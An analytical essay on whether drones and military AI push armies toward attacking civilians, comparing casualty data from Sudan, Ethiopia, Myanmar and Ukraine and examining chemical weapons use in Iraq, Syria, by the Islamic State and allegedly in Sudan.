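Sudan's war began in April 2023 as a power struggle between the army and the RSF. Although the RSF had no air force, it overran much of the capital, Khartoum, in the first weeks. The army was in serious trouble on the ground before drones did much to help the RSF, and it relied heavily on air power. In September 2023, an air attack killed more than 40 people at a market in the south of the city. The RSF blamed the army, which denied responsibility.

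Sudan's army and the RSF then both acquired drones from foreign backers. According to ACLED research reported in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026), the army gets its drones from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt, while the RSF gets its drones through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates, which denies arming the group. With drones, the RSF could strike cities hundreds of kilometres from its positions.

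Deaths from drones rose steeply as they spread.

| Period | Killed by drones | Who the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 380 | Civilians and fighters (ACLED) |
| 2025 | At least 2,670 | Civilians and fighters (ACLED) |
| January to April 2026 | At least 880 | Civilians (UN) |
| First three weeks of October 2026 | At least 306 | All deaths documented (UN) |

The 2024 figure follows from ACLED's finding that deaths rose by 600 per cent in 2025. Attacks rose by only 81 per cent, so the average attack killed almost four times as many people as in 2024. Heavier weapons, more crowded targets or both could explain this.

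The 880 civilians made up more than 80 per cent of the conflict-related civilian deaths the UN had documented for those four months, according to OHCHR's *Türk issues high alert on widening Sudan conflict*. The UN count had passed 1,000 by the end of May. Drones had become the main way both the weaker and stronger sides killed civilians.

These totals do not separate the army's victims from the RSF's, but some of the UN's findings on particular attacks do. In March 2026 the UN reported more than 200 civilian deaths from drones in just over a week. JURIST's *Drones strike civilians in Sudan, prompting UN concern* reports that strikes attributed to the army killed at least 152 of them, all in one state, West Kordofan. The incidents in October look different. allAfrica's *Sudan Drone Strikes Killed 306 in Three Weeks* (2026) gives details of attacks that together killed 260 people:

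| Attributed to | Deaths | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| The army | 25 | Shelters for displaced people |
| The RSF | 73 | Gold-mining areas, including a gathering of displaced people |
| Nobody by name | 162 | A truck carrying civilians, and three markets |

Two successive strikes on the truck caused 139 of the unattributed deaths. The truck was in territory under RSF control, which suggests the army was responsible. If it was, the army killed about twice as many people in these incidents as the RSF did; otherwise, the RSF killed more. Because one attack can reverse a three-week comparison of the two sides, monthly figures are weak evidence of which is more brutal.

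The RSF's record is better evidence about the weaker side than about the stronger one. The RSF kept attacking civilians even when it had drones that could reach the army's bases, contrary to what substitution would predict. The UN human rights office linked the attacks on gold mines to the war economy, and raised the concern that the attackers had chosen the mines for their value to the enemy. A side can have that motive whether it is winning or losing. The office also warned of a growing pattern of retaliation. The RSF reportedly sent drones against Khartoum in response to army air strikes on RSF-held Nyala. When both sides can hit each other's cities, retaliation can increase civilian deaths even if neither side is closer to defeat.

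The worst violence of the war was a massacre, not a drone campaign. In October 2025 the RSF captured the city of El Fasher after a siege of about 18 months and killed many of its people. PRIO's *Conflict trends*, which uses Uppsala's data, reports that deaths worldwide from deliberate attacks on civilians rose from 14,200 in 2024 to 76,500 in 2025. PRIO attributes most of the 2025 deaths to non-state forces in Sudan. The increase is about 23 times the number of people killed by drones in Sudan that year. The massacre closely fits the opportunity mechanism, because the RSF was winning, had the civilians at its mercy and faced little prospect of punishment.

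The number killed in El Fasher remains very uncertain. PBS's *Drone strikes have killed more than 1000 civilians in Sudan this year* cites an ACLED count of at least 59,000 civilians and fighters killed in the first three years of the war. That is smaller than the worldwide increase in deaths in Uppsala's data for 2025 alone, so the two projects must be treating the massacre very differently.

For the army, Sudan offers no clean before and after. It had lost ground before the RSF had many drones, it was already bombing from the air, and it received better drones of its own at about the same time as its enemy. The rise in civilian deaths since then is at least as consistent with new capability on both sides as with desperation on one. (An allegation that the army used chlorine in 2024 concerns a different kind of escalation.)

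### Ethiopia, where the government kept its lead

Ethiopia's government bought armed drones from Iran, the Emirates and Turkey in 2021, during its war with the Tigray People's Liberation Front. The drones helped turn back a Tigrayan advance towards the capital late that year. The worst danger to the government had passed by January 2022, but New Lines Magazine's *Evidence of drone strikes against civilian areas in Ethiopia* reports that the drones killed more than 100 civilians in Tigray in two weeks of that month, including at least 50 in a camp for displaced people.

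A peace deal ended that war in November 2022. The next year the government began fighting Fano, a loose alliance of Amhara militias that had been on its side. UCDP's *Ethiopia* describes Fano seizing large towns in August 2023 and bringing the regional government close to collapse. Fano's strength came from its many recruits, including trained fighters from a regional force that the government had ordered to disband. Fano never found a good defence against drones, and at the end of 2025 the army still had major advantages in drones, aircraft and artillery.

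The government killed many civilians anyway. In October 2024 it sent thousands of soldiers into Amhara and, according to UCDP, used air strikes even more indiscriminately than before. It used helicopters and drones to attack schools and offices where Fano fighters tended to shelter, and about 50 children died around the city of Bahir Dar. In the village of Arge, three drone strikes hit a market, a school and a health centre, killing more than 15 fighters and at least 24 civilians. allAfrica's *Ethiopian Army Kills Around 40 Allies in Amhara Drone Strike* cites a BBC report that a strike on another rural town in April 2025 killed more than 100 people.

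That title describes a January 2026 attack in which a drone hit a camp of pro-government militias. If the army could mistake its own allies for the enemy, it has probably killed some civilians by mistake too. But an army's repeated strikes on schools and markets when it can't tell who is inside can still amount to civilian victimisation.

Fighting with Tigrayan forces resumed in 2026, and the peace deal broke down. Amnesty International's *Lethal Artillery Strikes on Civilian Neighborhoods in Tigray's Alamata City* (2026) reports that artillery fire by Ethiopia's military and its local allies killed dozens of civilians in Alamata in September. In early October, drones killed nine people in a camp for the displaced at Shiraro, according to residents in allAfrica's *Drone Strikes Kill Civilians Including IDPs in Tigray's Shiraro and Adwa* (2026).

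At the end of the month, strikes on another camp, in Amhara, killed 16. A witness quoted in allAfrica's *Drone Strike Kills 16, Injures 22 At Hayiq Jari 2 IDP Camp* (2026) counted at least five strikes, about 15 minutes apart, on people in their shelters. A single misidentification seems unlikely to explain an attack that lasted an hour. The next day, a drone killed at least 12 people gathering grain spilled from a truck in the town of Rama. A strike had hit the truck the night before, according to Anadolu's *Drone strike kills 12 civilians collecting grain in Ethiopia's Tigray region*.

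Most of these accounts rely on residents and local officials, and some do not identify the attacker. The government is the most likely attacker because it has by far the larger drone fleet. AFP's *Drone strikes in Ethiopia kill at least 25* reports that the government had used its drones to win a "decisive advantage" over both groups of rebels within a month. Civilians were therefore dying in displacement camps while the government was winning, whereas strong-side desperation would lead us to expect such deaths when it was losing.

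Ethiopia is an imperfect example of a secure government, however. Before the government's offensive of October 2024, Fano had spent months cutting roads and had temporarily taken a border crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Fano tried to move from guerrilla attacks to conventional war and nearly captured several large towns, and the government responded with drone strikes almost every day. The army used more force when the rebels were more threatening, as Valentino and colleagues' work on mass killing would predict. But Fano became threatening without a drone force to match the army's, and the army kept its conventional advantage.

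### How similar were the rates of killing?

Amhara has about 23 million people, while Myanmar has about 54 million and Sudan about 50 million. The last column below adjusts each figure for population and converts it to a yearly rate.

| Campaign | Civilians killed from the air | Per month | Per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar's military, 2024 | 642 | 54 | 12 |
| Myanmar's military, August 2025 to January 2026 | 476 | 79 | 18 |
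| Ethiopia's government in Amhara, August 2023 to December 2024 | 823 | 48 | 25 |
| Both sides' drones in Sudan, January to April 2026 | 880 | 220 | 53 |

The 2024 figure for Myanmar comes from OHCHR (2025). The Amhara figure comes from the *Amhara Drone Strike Monitor* (2026), which relies mainly on an Amhara advocacy group with a reason to publicise every death. The figure may also include some fighters, since a single air strike can kill both fighters and civilians. ACLED's *Ethiopia Weekly Update (12 November 2024)* (2024) describes an air strike that killed 19 people, 16 of whom belonged to Fano. But even if only half of the 823 were civilians, the rate would be about 13 per million people per year, close to the rate for Myanmar's military in 2024.

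Either way, a government that kept its advantage was killing people from the air at about the same rate as, or a higher rate than, one that had just suffered historic defeats. An army can evidently bomb civilians on this scale without first losing its advantage. Defeat may still make an army's conduct worse, and the best evidence of that in these wars is the jump in Myanmar's air strikes after October 2023.

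The kind of drone also affects how many people each strike kills. Air strikes in the Monitor's count for Amhara killed about five people each on average, while the Myanmar military's drone strikes killed one person for every three strikes. Ethiopia's imported drones fire missiles, whereas many of Myanmar's are farm drones carrying one or two mortar rounds. The Amhara average is also raised by a communications blackout across much of the region, which makes observers more likely to hear of a strike if it kills many people. Even so, an advantage in expensive drones can be very dangerous for civilians.

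### How much can three wars show?

These wars differ in nearly every respect that could affect how a government treats civilians. Myanmar's army faced a national uprising, Sudan's faced a rival force that the state had built up, and Ethiopia's faced two regional rebellions. The armies had different habits before the drones came. Foreign patrons changed what each side could afford, and China's decision to support Myanmar's junta may have mattered as much as any weapon. With only three cases and so many differences, the similar rates of killing in Myanmar and Amhara could have many explanations.

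None of these governments is in much danger of being voted out for killing civilians in rebel areas, which could also hide the effect of desperation. If Chae is right that a government's strength restrains it only where such killing could hurt it politically, Ethiopia's lead in drones was unlikely to protect civilians. A democracy that lost its advantage to rebels with drones would be a better test, but none of these wars includes one.

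Comparing places within Myanmar would remove some of these problems. Drones reached different townships in different years, and ACLED records the date and location of each attack it knows of. Researchers could check whether air strikes on civilians rose more in townships where drones helped drive the army out than in townships that fell to ordinary infantry attacks. If strikes rose equally in both, the loss of ground would matter, and drones would matter only as one of several ways of causing it.

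## Did drones that slowed Russia's advance lead it to attack Ukrainian civilians more?

Ukraine is the best-documented case of a weaker state using drones to hold off a larger army. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU) verifies civilian casualties and sorts them by month, region and weapon. We can therefore check whether Russian attacks on civilians increased when Russian offensives failed, or when Russia itself had plenty of drones.

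### How drones slowed the Russian army

Both armies began using FPV drones in late 2022 and relied on them by 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. Drones now watch the ground up to 20 kilometres from the front, and pilots attack almost any military vehicle they see there. Tanks are easy to spot, so Russian commanders have largely stopped massing them and send infantry forward in small groups instead. These groups can take a village but can't turn a small gap into a breakthrough. Just Security attributes roughly 70 per cent of Russian losses since 2022 to drones, though most of those drone losses must have come in the later years, since artillery did much more of the killing at first.

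Russia has kept much of its conventional advantage. It still has more troops, bombers and missiles than Ukraine. It made around two million FPV drones in 2025, while Ukraine made nearly three million. The institute says Russian drone attacks on Ukrainian supply roads helped Russian troops advance around the town of Pokrovsk from August 2025.

People choose nearly all the targets on both sides. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025) reports a Ukrainian radio expert's warning that Russia has started using drones that find and attack targets without an operator. But pilots watching live video directed the short-range attacks on civilians that UN investigators have studied most closely.

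### The killings and sieges of 2022

The war was deadliest for civilians before either army had many FPV drones.

| Period | Civilians killed | Civilians injured | Killed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 24 February 2022 | about 8,400 | about 12,800 | about 820 |
| 2023 | 1,974 | 6,651 | 165 |
| 2024 | 2,088 | 9,138 | 174 |
| 2025 | 2,514 | 12,142 | 210 |
| January to October 2026 | 2,957 | 17,218 | 296 |

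The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from HRMMU's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026), and those for 2026 from HRMMU's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026* (2026). The 2022 row is the total for the whole war in Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026), almost 18,000 killed and 58,000 injured, minus the figures for the later years. Its death toll is higher than the 6,919 the UN had counted by 2 January 2023, according to UNN's *Civilian casualties in Ukraine increased by 35% in 2025*, because the monitors have kept verifying older cases.

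Even the higher figure is far too low. Russian forces encircled the port of Mariupol in early March 2022 and bombed it until the last defenders surrendered in May, and the UN has had little access since. Human Rights Watch and two partner groups later estimated that at least 8,000 more people died there in the year after the siege began than would have died in peacetime.

In the north, Russian troops occupied Bucha and other towns near Kyiv while their advance on the capital stalled. The UN human rights office documented the killing of 441 civilians in parts of three northern regions that Russia held until early April. Russia's government said the evidence from Bucha was staged. The Russian troops were exposed to attack and suspicious of residents, as soldiers had been in Italy in 1944.

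Russian forces attacked civilians both where their offensive was failing and where it was succeeding. The failure near Kyiv could have made some units more violent, but military AI contributed little to that failure. Ukraine stopped the Russian columns there mainly with artillery, anti-tank missiles and ambushes, though Turkish drones and small camera drones helped to some extent.

### The power grid from October 2022

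The timing of Russia's first attacks on the power grid is the best evidence that desperation drove them. In September 2022 Ukraine routed Russian forces in the Kharkiv region, and Russian missiles hit a large power station there on 11 September, during the retreat. Russia then began conscripting reservists, announced that it was annexing four Ukrainian provinces, and appointed Sergei Surovikin, who had commanded its forces in Syria, to run the war. On 10 October it launched the first nationwide wave of missiles and drones against cities and power facilities.

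President Putin presented the attack as retaliation for an explosion on the bridge to Crimea two days earlier. Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russian units had received orders on 2 and 3 October, before the explosion, to prepare the strikes. If so, retaliation was at most part of the reason.

But Russia had also just gained a cheap way to attack the grid, the Iranian Shahed drone, which it started using in September 2022, within weeks of the defeat. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine's *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure* (2026) reports that the waves of attacks grew in frequency, intensity and geographic range over the years. If defeat had been the only cause, the attacks should have become less intense once the front settled.

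The commission, a three-member panel investigating abuses in the war, interviewed 255 people who had lived through the winter of 2025–26. Temperatures fell to −21°C that winter, and millions of people faced long cuts to heating, power and water. The commission concluded that Russia had a state policy to deprive civilians of electricity and make them suffer, and that this was a crime against humanity. Russia says it hits energy facilities because they support Ukraine's army. Some of them do, since arms factories and railways need electricity. But the commission found that commanders who attacked heating plants in large cities knew the plants were indispensable to civilians in winter.

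### The drones over Kherson

Russia captured Kherson at the start of the invasion and withdrew across the Dnipro River on 11 November 2022, but still claimed the city as its territory. For the next year and a half, shelling was the main threat to residents. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine's *They are hunting us* (2025) finds that drone attacks on civilians were sporadic until July 2024, when they became systematic.

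Russian pilots on the far bank mostly used commercial drones, modified to drop explosives and fly back for more. The pilots chased people walking dogs, waiting for buses or riding bicycles, and attacked the ambulances that came for the wounded. The commission interviewed 91 residents and worked out where 124 videos were filmed. It found no soldiers or military equipment at the scene in the cases it investigated.

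Most attacks killed nobody. Kherson's governor reported about 3,300 drone attacks over 30 days in the summer of 2024, with seven deaths and 112 injuries. Their main effect was to make going outside dangerous. The commission judged that the attacks were primarily meant to spread terror and that they amounted to murder as a crime against humanity.

Five months later, the UN's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2025) extended the area from 100 to 300 kilometres along the river and added the crime of forcible transfer, because it found a coordinated policy of driving residents out. In some cases, one drone broke a hole in a roof, a second dropped an explosive through it, and others hovered to keep people from putting out the fire. Local authorities had counted more than 200 dead and 2,000 injured since July 2024. Truth Hounds' *Killzone*, a Ukrainian study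 that draws on 39 interviews with survivors and witnesses, also examines Russian attacks on civilians along the lower Dnipro.

Russia denies targeting civilians. It doesn't recognise the commission and didn't answer its 35 written requests for access, information and meetings. Russian officials also accuse Ukraine of drone attacks on civilians in occupied territory, but the commission could not check these claims without access.

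The pilots' supporters have made the denial harder to believe. One Telegram channel with more than 50,000 followers posted footage of attacks almost daily from late August 2024, and told residents that any movement in the "red zone" was a target. A policy of targeting anything that moves there counts as civilian victimisation even if the pilots sometimes believed they were attacking soldiers.

Later events also suggest that the attacks were under central control. During a temporary ceasefire in October 2026 around Oleshky, across the river from Kherson, HRMMU recorded no civilian casualties from attacks anywhere in the Kherson region, although mines still caused some. If crews had been acting on their own, the attacks would probably not have stopped so completely.

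### Attacks along the rest of the front

The Institute for the Study of War looked for the same practice elsewhere by collecting statements from Ukrainian local officials, prosecutors, police and emergency services between August and December 2025. It kept only those that specified both an FPV drone and a civilian target. These statements described 117 strikes, 47 of them in the Kharkiv region and 27 in Donetsk. The most common targets were civilian vehicles on roads.

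The institute suggests that the strikes are concentrated where Russia is attacking hardest, and that emptying towns makes them easier for Russian troops to enter. Its dataset is too weak to establish where the strikes are concentrated. It contains only one strike in the Kherson region, where the UN found daily attacks, so the regional totals may depend on how officials word their posts. The institute calls the data an illustrative sample. All the data come from one side's officials and cover only Russian strikes, so they can't show which army attacks civilians more.

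HRMMU's figures are better for measuring change. The table below counts people killed and injured together.

| Weapon | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range drones | 1,754 | 3,865 | +2,111 |
| Long-range missiles and drones | 3,100 | 5,125 | +2,025 |
| Everything else | 6,372 | 5,666 | −706 |
| Total | 11,226 | 14,656 | +3,430 |

Civilian casualties from short-range drones and long-range weapons rose by more than the total did, because casualties from artillery, bombs, mines and other causes fell by 706, or 11 per cent. Some drone attacks may therefore have replaced shelling. But even if all 706 casualties had shifted to short-range drones, that would explain only a third of the rise in casualties from those drones.

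### The long-range strikes of 2025 and 2026

Russia sharply increased its use of long-range weapons in June 2025, and nightly attacks with hundreds of drones and missiles became common. Strikes on Kyiv on 31 July killed 32 civilians, and an attack on the western city of Ternopil in November killed at least 38. Ukraine had struck Russian bombers at their bases on 1 June, so revenge may have influenced the timing of the first attacks. But revenge poorly explains why the campaign was still growing more than a year later, when Russia was making its own version of the Shahed drone in large numbers.

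In 2026 the toll rose much faster. OHCHR's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — June 2026* (2026) reports that short-range drones killed 89 civilians and injured 588 in June, their worst month of the war and about twice the monthly average for 2025. Total civilian casualties from January to October were 63 per cent higher than in the same months of 2025, with injuries up 68 per cent and deaths up 39 per cent. The count of deaths grew by 1,561 from July to October, compared with 1,396 in the first half of the year, though late verification may account for a little of that growth.

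By October, long-range weapons were causing 55 per cent of casualties, short-range drones 19 per cent and glide bombs 18 per cent. Glide bombs are ordinary aircraft bombs fitted with wings and satellite guidance. According to HRMMU's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026), bombs hit a school in Komyshuvakha on 2 November, including an underground shelter where people had come for aid. Ukrainian authorities reported 72 deaths, and HRMMU has confirmed that dozens of the dead were civilians. Using such bombs requires a large air force, which Russia had before the war and Ukraine's drones have not destroyed.

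Civilian casualties could have risen in 2026 because Russia was frustrated at the front, had more weapons or faced weaker Ukrainian defences, and casualty figures alone don't show which. The war with Iran had depleted American stocks of Patriot missiles, which probably made it harder for Ukraine to replace its own.

### Desperation, opportunity or habit?

The desperation mechanism fits the autumn of 2022 well but fits later years much less well. Russia had been gaining ground in Donetsk for months when the drone attacks around Kherson became systematic in July 2024. The front along the Dnipro had barely moved since late 2022, and Russia had suffered no new defeat there before the attacks. The surge of June 2025 also came while Russia was on the offensive.

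Drones have certainly caused Russia heavy losses, which make even an advancing army desperate under Downes's broader definition. That desperation could explain more attacks on civilians. But the Ukrainian general staff, which has reason to overstate Russian losses, put killed and wounded at a little over 400,000 in both 2024 and 2025, while civilian casualties rose by 31 per cent. Accumulated losses might still wear down a government's restraint, which would be consistent with the figures but very hard to test.

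The opportunity mechanism better explains the timing from 2024 onwards. The systematic drone attacks began 20 months after Russia lost Kherson, and in those months cheap drones went from a novelty to a mass-produced weapon. The pilots had little to fear from people across a wide river, and their supporters published incriminating evidence as entertainment. The institute notes that Russian forces also used the attacks to train pilots and test drones, a purpose that does not depend on how the war is going.

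Defeat could still have been the motive, since Russia may have wanted to punish Kherson from the day it withdrew but at first lacked the means. The wish to annex territory, Downes's other cause of attacks on civilians, could also explain a policy of driving people out of a province Russia claims. However, emptying Kherson's riverbank has not brought Russia any closer to holding the province.

A large supply of drones does not by itself explain Russia's attacks on civilians, because Ukraine had more FPVs. The institute cites a UN finding that 95 per cent of civilian harm from drones in January 2025 occurred in Ukrainian-held territory, and concludes that persistent attacks of this kind are uniquely Russian. UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025) gives 89 per cent for February 2022 to April 2025. Both figures probably overstate the difference, since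 the UN cannot visit occupied areas, but the gap is so large that missing reports are unlikely to explain all of it.

The remaining possibility is that Russia's armed forces were already accustomed to attacking civilians. The institute points to the mass bombing of Chechnya in two wars and the bombing of hospitals and bread queues in Syria. Russia's side completely controlled the air in Syria and lost few Russian soldiers there, so neither fear of defeat nor heavy losses explains those attacks well. Habit can explain why so many units took up the practice and why Russia attacked civilians in 2022 without cheap drones, but not why casualties were much higher in 2026 than in 2023.

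The habit may have begun with a military failure. Chechen fighters destroyed a Russian armoured column in Grozny on New Year's Eve 1994, and Russia then shelled much of the city to ruins. When Russia returned in 1999, it bombarded Grozny heavily before sending in most of its infantry. An army can keep using a method after the desperation that led to it has passed. The strong-side desperation argument would then partly explain attacks on civilians the first time a weaker enemy stops an army, but would explain much less in later wars.

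Drones also endanger civilians by changing how soldiers move. AI Frontiers reports that Russian troops have used civilian cars and clothes to avoid Ukrainian drones, which gives pilots a reason to suspect every car. AI could make this worse, since a Ukrainian soldier quoted there had seen guidance software lock on to vehicles whether or not they were civilian. AI could also make intent harder to prove. Investigators of the Kherson attacks relied on video showing what the pilot could see, but if software had chosen the target, a commander could blame a software error.

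### Ukraine's choice of targets

Ukraine is the weaker belligerent, so its conduct tests the substitution mechanism. Its long-range drones have struck air bases, arms factories and, above all, the energy industry. Humanity & Inclusion's *HI statement on the use of explosive weapons in populated areas* (2026) describes the energy targets as mainly Russian oil and gas facilities, and says the organization has no verified data on the effects. Refineries make fuel for the army and oil exports help fund it, so the military case for these attacks is much stronger than the case for chasing a cyclist with a drone.

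Ukraine's attacks on the electricity supply are closer to what Russia does. OHCHR documented a sharp rise in Ukrainian attacks on power facilities in occupied Crimea in June 2026, and at least 12 of these attacks caused power cuts. Ukraine attacked the grid in occupied territory again in October. The UN commission examined Ukrainian strikes on energy infrastructure but could not investigate their effects on civilians because Russia gave it no access.

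Counts of the people killed by these and other Ukrainian attacks differ greatly. Of the 2,514 deaths that HRMMU verified in Ukraine in 2025, 2,395 came from Russian attacks on government-held territory. Most of the other 119 were presumably in occupied areas. Russian authorities reported another 253 civilian deaths inside Russia, which HRMMU could not verify. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Analysts say 2025 was deadliest year of war* (2026) cites a count by the Conflict Intelligence Team, an independent Russian group, of 2,919 civilian deaths on both sides. Of these, 2,348 were in unoccupied Ukraine and 571, about a fifth, were in Russia or occupied territory.

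The ratio may have narrowed since. For October 2026, Russian statements collected by HRMMU add up to at least 90 civilians killed in occupied territory and 59 in Russia. HRMMU verified 360 deaths in government-held territory that month, about 2.4 times the combined Russian figure. If the Russian figures are right, deaths inside Russia that month were almost three times the 2025 monthly average. The figures do not separate deliberate attacks from accidents, such as a drone that falls on a block of flats after air defences hit it.

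Ukraine's record fits substitution only loosely, because before it got drones it had no campaign of terror against Russian civilians for them to replace. Its dependence on foreign support explains its choice of targets at least as well, since the European and American governments that supply it with money and weapons would object to attacks on Russian homes. For long periods, several of them forbade Ukraine to fire donated missiles into Russia, but they have less control over the drones that Ukraine builds itself.

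Pressure to answer Russia in kind also comes from within Ukraine's army. AI Frontiers reports that Ukraine changed its drone training so that pilots treat more ambiguous targets as threats, and quotes a soldier who thinks Ukraine should respond to Russian violations accordingly. Others at the front wanted limits, including a unit commander who would use AI only to guide munitions to coordinates people had already set.

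## Do belligerents turn to chemical weapons when conventional force fails?

The use of chemical weapons is in one way a better test of desperation than attacks on civilians, because armies very rarely use gas by mistake, while a shell that hits a market may have been aimed at a barracks. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of gas in war, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans possessing it, so a government that uses gas knowingly takes a legal and political risk. If conventional failure pushes governments to take that risk, they should start using gas after defeats and stop after victories. AI played no known part in any of the best-documented cases, and the older ones predate cheap drones.

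### Iraq in the 1980s

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980 with the better-equipped army and expected a short war. By the summer of 1982, Iran had recovered most of the lost land and was sending large numbers of infantry across the border. Iraq began using mustard gas against these attacks in 1983, and in March 1984 UN investigators confirmed the use of mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun. This is close to strong-side desperation, because the better-equipped side turned to gas after its tanks and aircraft had failed to win the war.

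But gas had become a routine part of Iraqi attacks, and Iraq kept using it after it began winning. In April 1988 it used gas heavily while recapturing the Faw peninsula in about two days, and it did so again in the offensives that recovered most of its remaining lost territory by July.

The Iraqi government also gassed Kurds inside Iraq from April 1987. Its deadliest attack, on the town of Halabja on 16 March 1988, killed up to 5,000 people. That attack followed a local defeat, as Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters had just taken the town. Other gas attacks were part of the Anfal, a campaign to empty the Kurdish countryside. Human Rights Watch later estimated that the Anfal killed at least 50,000 people, most of whom Iraqi forces rounded up and shot. The campaign's last wave, which included more gas attacks, began on 25 August 1988, five days after the ceasefire with Iran, when Iraq was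 in no danger of defeat.

Iraq had faced few consequences for using gas. In 1986 the UN Security Council condemned its use but imposed no sanctions, and several governments that feared an Iranian victory kept helping Iraq.

### Syria from 2012

The best data on chemical attacks come from Syria. In *Nowhere to Hide*, written for the Berlin think tank Global Public Policy Institute, Schneider and Lütkefend (2019) reviewed 498 reports of chemical attacks there and found credible evidence for 336. According to EA WorldView, they attributed 328 of these to Bashar al-Assad's government and eight to the Islamic State. About nine in ten of the government's attacks used chlorine.

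International investigators examined far fewer attacks but also held the government responsible for several. A joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors compliance with the convention, blamed the government for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015. It also blamed the government for a sarin nerve agent attack that killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The OPCW then set up its own team to identify attackers. In a statement to the OPCW's Executive Council, Ukraine (2026) welcomed that team's fifth report, on an attack in Kafr Zeita. Assad's government always denied using chemical weapons.

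The first credibly reported chemical attack took place in Homs in December 2012. By then the Syrian government had lost control of large areas and was regularly bombing cities, so gas was one more step in an escalation that had begun months earlier. Later peaks in chemical attacks coincided with big battles, some of which the government was losing and others it was winning.

| Peak in chemical attacks | The government's position |
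|---|---|
| Hama, spring 2014 | Struggling to stop a rebel offensive |
| Idlib, spring 2015 | Losing almost the whole province |
| Aleppo, 2016 | Retaking the rebel-held part of the city |
| Eastern Ghouta, early 2018 | Crushing the last large rebel area near Damascus |

Russia's air force joined the Syrian war in September 2015 and turned it in the government's favour, but the chemical attacks continued until the spring of 2018. They should have become rare after Russia intervened if fear of defeat had been their main cause.

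The government was desperate in Idlib, where a rebel coalition took the provincial capital in four days and then most of the province. Between March and June 2015 the government carried out 58 chlorine attacks there, but only three hit areas the two sides were fighting over. The average target moved from 1.25 settlements behind the front line in March to 3.8 by June. When rebels trapped up to 150 government fighters in a hospital near Jisr al-Shughour, the air force used chlorine on two villages five and six settlements away rather than on the besiegers.

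Schneider and Lütkefend conclude that the attacks were collective punishment by a government short of soldiers, meant to make life in rebel areas so unbearable that people would abandon the rebels or leave. Valentino and colleagues argue that governments do much the same in guerrilla wars. Rebel commanders told Schneider and Lütkefend that failing to protect civilians had done more to break them than the government's ground offensives had. On this account, the government was weak but did not use gas as a last attempt to defend its positions.

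This explanation may not fit over a third of the attacks. Of the 336 attacks, 123 took place around Damascus, where government fighters mainly aimed chlorine at rebel trenches and tunnels, and these may have had a more ordinary military purpose. It is also hard to tell how much gas added to the punishment. Medical workers counted 188 deaths from chlorine in about 300 attacks, while the UN later estimated that more than 300,000 civilians died in the first ten years of the war. Chlorine spread fear, partly because it made the basements where people hid from bombs unsafe, but conventional weapons caused nearly all the deaths. The same units often used both, which suggests that gas had become a routine addition to ordinary bombing.

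The Syrian government also had good reason to expect little punishment. In August 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons a "red line". A year later, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, he put off air strikes in return for Syria's promise to give up its chemical weapons. About 90 per cent of the attacks in the dataset came after that. Chlorine was less likely than sarin to make headlines, because it killed far fewer people.

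The United States launched missiles at Syrian targets in April 2017 and, with Britain and France, in April 2018. The chemical attacks continued after the first strike but largely stopped after the second. GPPi, the Berlin institute, had found credible evidence of only 13 attacks after the second strike when it updated its data in May 2020. That strike may have deterred the government, but by then the government was also running out of rebel towns to attack. Douma, where the chlorine attack that prompted the 2018 strike killed at least 43 people, was the last rebel-held town outside Damascus, and it surrendered at about the same time.

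### The Islamic State

The Islamic State also began using chemical weapons before it was losing. Reports of its chlorine attacks in Iraq date from 2014, the year it captured Mosul. UN and OPCW investigators found that it used mustard agent at Marea, in northern Syria, in August 2015, three months after it took Ramadi and Palmyra. They found that it used mustard agent again at Umm Hawsh in September 2016, when it was in retreat.

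Analysts at IHS Conflict Monitor counted at least 52 chemical attacks by Islamic State in Iraq and Syria by November 2016. The Berlin dataset lists eight, but it covers only Syria and has a stricter standard of evidence. As the battle for Mosul began, commanders feared that the group would use gas on a large scale, but it made only small attacks.

Most of the explanations fit this case poorly. The group was close to losing its largest city, did not respect the taboo, and already faced about as much force as its enemies could bring. Desperation should then have had its strongest effect, and deterrence almost none. The most likely reason it did not do more with chemical weapons is that it couldn't, since air strikes had killed some of its specialists and it was losing the territory where they worked.

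### Sudan in 2024

If the allegations against Sudan's army are true, it is the clearest recent case of a stronger side turning to chemical weapons out of desperation. The army had lost most of Khartoum before the RSF had many drones, so military AI did not cause those losses. Osman's *Leaked files shed new light on Sudan Army's alleged chemical weapons program* summarises a New York Times investigation which found that the army turned to chlorine in 2024 to break the stalemate. In intercepted messages, a brigadier general proposed using it to gain an edge in the battle for the capital.

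In January 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the commander of Sudan's army, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, for the alleged use of chemical weapons, but published no evidence. On 24 April it formally determined that Sudan's government had used them in 2024, according to the State Department's spokesperson, Bruce (2025), in *Imposing Measures On Sudan For Its Use Of Chemical Weapons*. More sanctions followed in June 2025 and July 2026.

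The broadcaster France 24 released the first public evidence in October 2025, as Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025) explains. France 24 identified two apparent chlorine attacks north of Khartoum in September 2024, one at a military base and one at the al-Jaili oil refinery, which the RSF then controlled. The army retook the refinery in January 2025, according to ADF Magazine's *Evidence Supports Claim That Sudan Army Used Chlorine Gas Against RSF* (2025).

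Sudan's government rejects the American charges as "baseless" and "political blackmail", as Arab News' *Sudan army used chlorine twice in Khartoum area attacks in 2024* (2025) reports. It set up a national committee, which said in an interim report in July 2026 that it had found no evidence of chemical weapons in the places it examined. The government also says Washington ignored its invitation to send experts, according to Flatoff's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (2026). The committee's independence is doubtful because, according to the leaked files, one of its advisers was the brigadier general who had run the chlorine programme.

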